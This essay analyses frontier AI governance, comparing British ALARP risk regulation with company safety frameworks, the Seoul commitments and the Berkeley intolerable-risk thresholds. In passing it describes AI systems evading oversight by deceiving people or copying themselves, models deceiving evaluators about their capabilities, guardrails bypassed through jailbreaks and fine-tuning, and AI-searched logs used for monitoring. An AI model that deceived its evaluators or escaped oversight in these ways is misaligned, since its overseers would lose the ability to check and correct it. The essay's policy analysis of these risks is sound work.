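# Intolerable-risk thresholds and the ALARP principle in frontier AI governance

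## Risk limits and the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

Safety regulators have two main ways of deciding when a dangerous activity is safe enough. One is to set a limit in advance that the risk must never exceed. The other is to require more safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth, which British regulators call reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Both ideas come from the regulation of mines, factories and nuclear power stations. Governments and AI companies are now trying to apply them to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would treat a risk as intolerable. A separate question is whether a company must keep making a model safer when its risk is already below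 the threshold.

In this debate, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use that definition in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and British inspectors use much the same one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *ALARP "at a glance"*, distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is anything that could do harm. Water on a staircase is a hazard; the risk is how likely somebody is to slip on it and how bad the fall would be. Business managers often use the word more loosely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, so a late product launch is also a risk. They prefer the safety definition for frontier AI because it keeps attention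 on harm to people.

### The legal origin of ALARP

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. In a personal-injury claim against the body that ran Britain's coal mines, the court had to interpret a regulation that required precautions only so far as they were "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said the phrase requires the owner to weigh the "quantum of risk" against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

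ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the firm must adopt the measure unless it can prove that the costs exceed the benefits by a wide margin. HSE gives its staff two extreme examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but plainly not to spend the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

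The phrase is central to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers, and everyone else their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawyers shorten this to SFAIRP, while engineers use ALARP. HSE treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

The statutory duty does not mention gross disproportion, though. Regulators took the test from Edwards, which predates the Act and was not a criminal case, according to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*. In the Supreme Court case Quantum v Baker, Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, as quoted in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* by the law firm Burges Salmon. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*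 (2025). The Taskforce, which the prime minister had commissioned, wanted ministers to replace the test with plain proportionality. The government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). But in September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that official clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The British test may therefore become less strict, but writers on AI, including Koessler and colleagues, have adopted the gross disproportion version.

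### How regulators judge compliance

Inspectors seldom do the weighing from scratch. HSE settles the great majority of cases by comparing what an operator does with recognised good practice. This means standards that HSE has judged sufficient to satisfy the law, after discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. An operator who wants to use a different method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

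The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes the same approach on nuclear sites. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), ONR tells inspectors that good practice has no legal force of its own. It is the regulator's view of what the law requires, and a court makes the final decision. ONR also distinguishes good practice, which is enough to meet the legal duty, from best practice, which goes beyond it. HSE likewise tells its staff not to enforce a high standard merely because a few firms have adopted it.

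Existing good practice does not fully cover new technology, so HSE goes back to first principles. The operator follows whatever good practice applies, looks for further measures to reduce the risk, and takes them unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. ONR summarizes this as two questions: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't the operator do it? Frontier AI falls into this category of new technology, since Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about managing its risks.

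Most of these judgements are qualitative. For the harder ones, operators convert both sides into money. The arithmetic fits on one line in UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views. An operator may leave a measure out if

costs ÷ benefits > DF

where DF, the disproportion factor, is the number of times the benefit that the cost may reach before it counts as gross.

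Nobody has fixed the value of the disproportion factor (DF). The courts have given no authoritative guidance, and HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis offer only rules of thumb from the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. An operator may count lost profit as a cost, but whether it can afford the measure is irrelevant. Neither regulator lets an operator use cost-benefit analysis as the whole argument or as a way around good practice.

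HSE denies that this forces standards up indefinitely. It says operators should review new methods as they appear but need not adopt one whose cost is grossly disproportionate, and inspectors should accept looser controls if a hazard proves smaller than expected. The Taskforce argued, however, that operators and inspectors on nuclear sites had come to treat good practice as compulsory, so that the features of the latest plant became the minimum for the next. Its report describes one reactor design that gained expensive air filters during regulatory assessment, for a cut in emissions of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Taskforce was looking for waste, and a few cases cannot show how common the problem is. But its explanation, that operators often expect complying to take less effort than arguing, is plausible.

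### Three zones, with a limit at the top

An operator can satisfy ALARP and still expose people to a very high risk if every remaining safety measure is prohibitively expensive. British regulators addressed this gap after the Sizewell B inquiry, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power is tolerable. HSE published a first version in February 1988 and a fuller one in 1992, then extended the scheme to all industries in 2001.

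The scheme has three zones. For a member of the public, a risk of death from a nuclear plant above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between those two figures, the risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it to ALARP. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) defines "tolerable" as a willingness to live with a risk for the sake of certain benefits, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly, and not as contentment with the risk. The higher the risk, the more the cost of a safety measure must outweigh its benefit before the operator can justify leaving it out. The Taskforce reports that, in practice, regulators have applied a disproportion factor of 10 at the upper threshold and 1 at the lower.

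The legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three zones, so the usual diagrams of the scheme, which show ALARP as the middle band, are slightly misleading. The zones are policy, and ONR uses them to decide where its inspectors should spend their time. Below the lower line, ONR will not usually press the operator to reduce risk further, but the operator's duty remains.

The upper limit is also mostly policy. Only the radiation dose limits, 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public, bind operators by law. If a plant exceeds any of the other limits, ONR expects urgent action and considers shutting it down. ONR will let the plant continue only if the operator shows that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk further in the short term, and has a clear plan for reducing it later. This exception exists because closing some facilities, such as radioactive waste stores,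 does not remove the hazard. ONR (2026) has proposed replacing its "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", and Burges Salmon's *ONR launches consultation on updated Safety Assessment Principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final text.

The standard form of ALARP already includes an upper limit on risk, so a regulator does not have to choose between thresholds and ALARP. It can impose only a limit, only a duty to reduce risk, or both.

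The United States may soon rely on little more than dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to abandon ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable", which ONR treats as equivalent to ALARP) while leaving maximum doses unchanged. A "graded approach", with set actions for facilities to take, would replace it. Supporters of the change think the duty had become open-ended. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey says that ALARA was a fair idea, but that in practice it forced companies into increasingly stringent measures and left the meaning of "reasonable" ambiguous.

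### An invented example

The plant in this example, its costs and the value placed on a life are invented. The plant exposes each of 100 members of the public to a yearly risk of death of 5 in 100,000, which falls in the middle zone. A new safety system would halve that risk for 20 years.

Without the system, the expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.00005 = 0.005 a year. Halving it averts 0.0025 deaths a year, or 0.05 over 20 years. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £100,000. If "gross" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £300,000. The operator must then install the system if it costs £250,000, but not if it costs £1 million.

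The result depends heavily on the factor of three. With a factor of 2, the operator could refuse the £250,000 system, and with a factor of 10, the £1 million system would be exactly at the limit. Discounting matters less here. At the effective rate of 1.5 per cent a year that HSE gives for safety benefits, the £100,000 benefit shrinks to about £86,000, and the £250,000 system still costs slightly less than three times that amount.

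Now suppose the yearly risk is 2 in 10,000, double the upper limit, and the only way to halve it costs £5 million. The same arithmetic gives 0.2 deaths averted, worth £400,000, so three times the benefit is £1.2 million. Because the measure costs more than that, ALARP alone would let the operator keep running the plant without it, but with an upper limit the operator must cut the risk or close the plant, whatever the cost.

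| Rule | Yearly risk of 5 in 100,000 | Yearly risk of 2 in 10,000, with a £5 million remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | No measure required, however cheap | Cut the risk or close |
| Reduction duty alone | £250,000 system required, £1 million system not | No action required |
| Both | £250,000 system required, £1 million system not | Cut the risk or close |

The table treats the limit as absolute, which is stricter than ONR's actual policy.

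### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk limit needs a unit, such as deaths per year for a power station. Choosing a unit is harder for AI, and Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguish three kinds of threshold.

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly that long, so engineers estimate the failure rate from data on the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only when both fail in the same hour, the combined rate is 1 in 10 billion. Accident records from millions of flights then show whether such estimates were accurate.

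Risk thresholds are attractive because they measure what people care about, but there are no trustworthy estimates of AI risk to compare with them. There is no long record of catastrophic AI failures to count, and misuse attempts depend on human adversaries, who do not fail at a steady rate as valves do. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates to be still highly unreliable.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving instructions good enough to help someone acquire a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for that far more easily than they can estimate a probability of mass death. But risk also depends on how many people would want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared society is. The test does not measure these factors, so two equally capable models can carry very different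 risks.

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, which developers can measure easily and forecast before training starts. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. But training compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is an imperfect guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a release is safe.

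Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company first choose a risk threshold, then build a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm, and use the model to find the capability at which the risk would cross the threshold. Nuclear regulators have long done something similar. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation starts from a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of death and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds a 5 per cent risk of death. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, which a plant can use in its planning.

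The conversion is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The 5 per cent figure assumes that harm stays proportional to dose however small the dose, which some critics dispute. The Taskforce also complains that the resulting dose is less than a hundredth of what the average Briton receives in a year. Risk models for AI have much less science behind them. In 2024 the companies had mostly not attempted the full conversion. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but seldom how likely that was.

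## What was promised at Seoul and what followed

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks.

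*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) has eight clauses. Under clause II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It may define them using measures such as a model's capabilities or an estimate of risk, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. Under clause IV, it may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the risk left after safety measures would stay below the threshold. If no safety measures can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company makes this judgement itself, but it has to explain what part outsiders play in the assessment, "if at all".

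In the terms of British nuclear regulation, the companies accepted an upper limit on risk without ALARP, because none of the eight clauses obliges them to make a model safer once its risk is below the threshold. Clause V comes closest. In it, companies promise to keep investing in risk assessment and to look for additional safety measures, but they need those measures only "to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds", so a company comfortably below the thresholds has already done enough. In the preamble, companies also promise to follow current best practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, and these may further reduce risks already below the threshold as a by-product. The text applies a disproportion test to disclosure, not to safety measures. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree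 "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

### The governments' separate statement

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to work on thresholds of their own. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes these as the point at which risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". The companies' threshold is different, because it marks the point at which safeguards are no longer enough. Suppose a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, but its developer has reliably blocked it from doing so. The model is above the ministers' threshold, because the risk would be severe without the block, but below the companies' threshold, because the block works. A government could therefore use the ministers' threshold to decide which models need safeguards.

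The ministers gave two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is a model's ability to meaningfully help non-state groups acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not say anybody should stop developing a model with these capabilities, and they expressed only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the talks but is not among the signatories.

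### What arrived by the Paris deadline

The companies delivered more than the governments did. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve published policies in the March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one, and the other two policies came from Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute as signatories without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

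A company could also publish a document without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the sixteen companies against every component of the promise and found that ten fell short, including Meta and xAI. It gave six companies an F and none higher than a B-. The number of policies then stopped growing, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

The declaration from the Paris summit contained no shared thresholds, and Britain and the United States, which had both supported the Seoul statement, declined to sign it. Legislators in the European Union and California have since written safety frameworks into law, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

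During the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, tried to revive the international effort. They called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that no AI system may do and that no one may use AI to do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and an agreement by then looks unlikely.

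### Why companies chose capability thresholds

Three days before the Paris summit, the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, set out the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It accepted that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. But it found them hard to implement, because AI developers have no accident record like aviation's, may face unprecedented kinds of failure, and cannot easily model how millions of people will use a system. The Forum also saw a political difficulty in deciding how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits, a decision it thought needed discussion among many parties.

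Like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum would use training compute only as a first filter. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute than expected, and a strict compute limit would make evaluators test many large, harmless models. The Forum therefore called capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between the other two types of threshold, but acknowledged that they can fail to reflect how people will use a model after release.

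This is a reasonable argument for using capability thresholds for now. It gives weaker support to the claim that the Seoul promise has been kept, because a capability is only a sign that risk may be high. To know whether the risk is intolerable, a company also has to judge how well its safeguards work, which involves most of the difficulty the Forum wanted to avoid.

The Forum described a fourth option, outcome-based thresholds, which Meta had adopted that month. Meta starts from a catastrophe it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then writes threat scenarios that describe the steps that could lead to that catastrophe. In one, a small cell of low-skilled people learns to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. Meta then tests whether its model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The advantage is that a scenario can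 stay the same while models change. It also gives evaluators a reason to choose one test over another, whereas a bare list of capabilities may include many with harmless uses.

### Compared with what?

Almost every misuse threshold measures how much a model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, so the result depends on the baseline, and the companies have not settled which baseline to use. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with known biological or chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Meta's test of whether its model would "uniquely" enable an attack has no fixed date, so the model would not meet that test if attackers could already do the same thing with a rival's model.

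The choice of baseline matters a great deal when models improve in small steps. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success using the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models adds one percentage point. If each developer compares its model with the one before, each finds an increase of only one point, even though the fifth model is five points above the 2021 baseline.

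A fixed baseline prevents this drift, but a company that holds its model back under it may prevent very little harm once several rivals have released equally capable models. Companies have used this point to justify loosening their promises.

### What the frameworks require

A December 2025 assessment scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The absolute scores are not very informative, since a young industry should perhaps not be expected to match aviation. It is more telling that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have closed much of the gap by adopting practices already in use. Vague wording was a major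 fault, because it made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept its word.

The promise to stop, which covers both development and deployment, is the easiest part of the Seoul text to check. METR's December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, and Cohere had neither.

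OpenAI uses two levels in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then put safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model is "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

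Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route. Before general release of a model that has reached one, the company must make a case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In the February 2025 edition, the company wrote that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

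"Sufficiently" and "acceptable" carry most of the weight in these promises, and neither company attaches a number to them.

Anthropic went further in loosening its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes an earlier version under which the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

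*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This fairly corrects anyone who thought the old pledge was unbreakable, but it also means the pledge was weaker than the Seoul wording, which has no exception for what competitors do. The Seoul signatories did reserve the right to change their approaches as the science evolved, provided they explained their reasons publicly.

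Competitors' conduct can also make Anthropic's policy stricter. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their overall level of risk reduction and delay until it does. This second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not promise to.

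One of these commitments resembles ALARP. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic must make "a significant effort" to meet the same standard, even if no threshold is near. This is somewhat like how British regulators judge operators against recognised good practice. But the British duty goes further, requiring operators to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Anthropic also need not delay a release while it works to match a competitor.

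Axios reported in July 2026 that the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk and the panel shares many of its concerns, so the grades should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's change, at least, is clear from its own policy.

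### Anthropic crosses a threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI development. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of capability improvement it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

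Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in one year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of the company's risk report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a remark that the company might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

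METR spent 11 weeks on its own investigation, with access to internal performance data, staffing records and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

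Readers cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping such secrets, and publishing them might well have made the race worse, but the public has to take the central number largely on trust.

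METR also reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about capability and does not measure harm.

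On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the safety documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

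The episode shows that applying a threshold takes judgement even when it contains a number. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 leaves open whether the true figure is above 2, and an expectation about future models is even harder for outsiders to verify. Anthropic had also revised the definition in July, after questions about whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it equally. Anthropic decided that it would not in that case, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

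Crossing it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy's planned measures at this threshold are:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour;
- systematic assessments of how its models behave, including attempts to look inside them;
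- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than outside participants in its bug bounty programme do;
- published risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

Anthropic had already completed one of these, the goal for internal testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did so on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties for biological-weapons safeguards. METR had also reviewed the relevant section of the August report. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do far more at this threshold, including making a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states could not significantly increase their chances of causing a catastrophe with the model. It does not guarantee that it will meet that standard itself.

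Anthropic also did not slow down on its own. It released Mythos 5.2 the same month, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Under Anthropic's policy, the next full risk report is due by the end of February 2027. If it covers models above the threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer an almost complete version and let that reviewer publish any disagreement.

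## The Berkeley recommendations for intolerable-risk thresholds

The companies wrote their own thresholds. An outside proposal came in February 2025 from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC). Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments cannot leave this job to industry, and they recommend thresholds for eight categories of risk:

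- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- cyber attacks;
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- deception;
- toxic content, including sexual images of children;
- discrimination;
- socioeconomic disruption.

The Berkeley recommendations define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or a society's values. The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a system failure or a chain of unintended events. The definition does not specify how bad a harm must be to count as severe, and the authors decline to recommend a standard scale.

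The Berkeley researchers' first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people could exploit. After a workshop that December and a new draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, they added harms that build up slowly. They had come to think that the most likely damage would come from the combined effect of many AI systems in critical fields, for instance through unchecked automation of jobs or large-scale discrimination. They also worried that a narrow focus on futuristic capabilities would let companies avoid responsibility for present harms. Both points are reasonable, but the added harms depend much more on how people use a model than on what it can do in a laboratory, so thresholds for them are harder to test.

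### What the thresholds measure

| Category | Recommended threshold | Can evaluators measure it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers and manuals for malicious weapon use | Fairly well, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not |
| Model autonomy | The model can do any of several things, such as copy itself, help develop lethal autonomous weapons or substantially accelerate AI research | Partly: self-copying is testable, but "substantially" has no number |
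| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety | Poorly, because successful deception hides the evidence |
| Socioeconomic disruption | Systems can displace many jobs without adequate protections such as a basic income, leaving large groups with no means to live | Hardly at all |

Whether a model crosses the jobs threshold depends on welfare policy as much as on AI. The same model could cross it in a country with no safety net but not in one with a generous safety net, and no developer can test for that. Confirmation that large groups had become destitute would also come too late, because the authors want thresholds to prevent harm in advance.

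Discrimination is easier to measure. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes between demographic groups, with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicating little disparity. If a lender using AI approved 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the ratio would be 0.75, outside that range. But the ratio depends on how the lender uses the model, and another lender might get a different one.

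The autonomy threshold is less cautious than the authors intended. They write that the limit should come several levels before a model can copy itself, but their table lists self-copying as the threshold. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's models have probably crossed both the Berkeley threshold for accelerating AI research and the company's own.

A case study on misinformation deals with a harm that depends on how a model is used. An error in medical advice matters more than the same error in advice on houseplants, so the authors recommend separate limits for each field. Each limit would combine the model's reliability with how far and how fast its errors could spread. Reliability includes calibration, meaning that answers the model gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right about 90 per cent of the time. If uncertainty and estimated risk are both high, the authors would keep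 the model out of sensitive uses but would not necessarily stop its development.

### Setting the limit at "substantial"

The Berkeley recommendations develop their method most fully for CBRN weapons. It relies on uplift studies, in which one group plans a mock attack using only the internet and another also has the AI model. Experts then rate the plans for accuracy, completeness or chance of success, and the difference between the groups' ratings is the model's uplift. Internet search is a suitable baseline for novices. For skilled attackers, the paper suggests also comparing the model with specialist textbooks and technical documents that are not freely available online.

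Raman and colleagues say that small increases should prompt further testing and more investment in safety rather than a ban. A large study can find a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter in practice, and they say a 10 per cent rise in accuracy could be one example. Forbidding every detectable increase would therefore punish developers for building sensitive tests.

At the other extreme is a "severe" increase, which lets a non-expert perform at expert level. The authors set the limit lower, at a "substantial" increase, to leave a margin of safety for errors in measurement and for capabilities that testers fail to bring out. A model crosses the limit if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

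- raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the attack plan by at least 25 points;
- on other measures, takes a novice at least halfway to expert level, provided that this is a rise of at least 10 points.

These numbers make the CBRN threshold much easier to apply than the promises of "sufficient" safeguards in company frameworks. But their basis is thin, because the authors set the 25 points to match an early-warning line that Anthropic was already using for accuracy, rather than deriving them from an estimate of how many people might die.

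A rise in percentage points can also hide a large change in risk. Suppose a model increases an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 20 per cent. The attack becomes twenty times as likely to succeed, but the rise is only 19 points, so the model stays below the 25-point limit. If experts succeeded 30 per cent of the time, the halfway rule would put this model over the threshold, but that rule applies only when a study has not measured the probability of success or the quality of the plan. A 25-point limit does not look especially cautious for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

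### Leaving safeguards out of the test

Under the Seoul commitments, a company may count its safeguards when it judges whether a risk is intolerable. Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should apply to what the model can do without safeguards. They argue that users can get around virtually all guardrails with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks) or remove them by training the model further on new examples (fine-tuning). Under a threshold that counted the guardrails, a company would therefore judge a dangerous model safe until someone broke them.

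The authors limited this judgement to the safeguards of early 2025. It could become too pessimistic for models that companies run on their own servers, because a company can monitor those models, fix weaknesses or withdraw access.

None of this is possible with an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Users can fine-tune it privately, and the developer can never recall it. The authors therefore want an especially wide margin for these models, such as a limit halfway to expert level. They also want evaluators to fine-tune a model before its release, because its users will. As fine-tuning becomes cheaper, more people will be able to add dangerous abilities to a model that passed its original test, so the limits may need to tighten over time.

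### An invented example of the two statistical tests

An uplift study produces an estimate, and the true effect may be larger. Raman and colleagues say a developer can check whether the average uplift is below a limit, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true value.

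In this invented example, the limit is a 20-point rise in task success. A study with 100 participants finds an average rise of 12 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 22.

- **Average:** 12 is below 20, so the model passes.
- **Upper end:** 22 is above 20, so the model fails.

The lower end of the interval is above zero, so the study has detected an effect, but it has not shown whether the effect is intolerable. The authors say a larger study should follow when an interval overlaps the limit.

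The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of participants. With 400 people instead of 100, the margin on each side would fall from 10 points to 5. If the average stayed at 12, the new interval would be 7 to 17 and the model would pass both tests. If the average rose to 16, the interval would be 11 to 21 and the model would still fail the second test.

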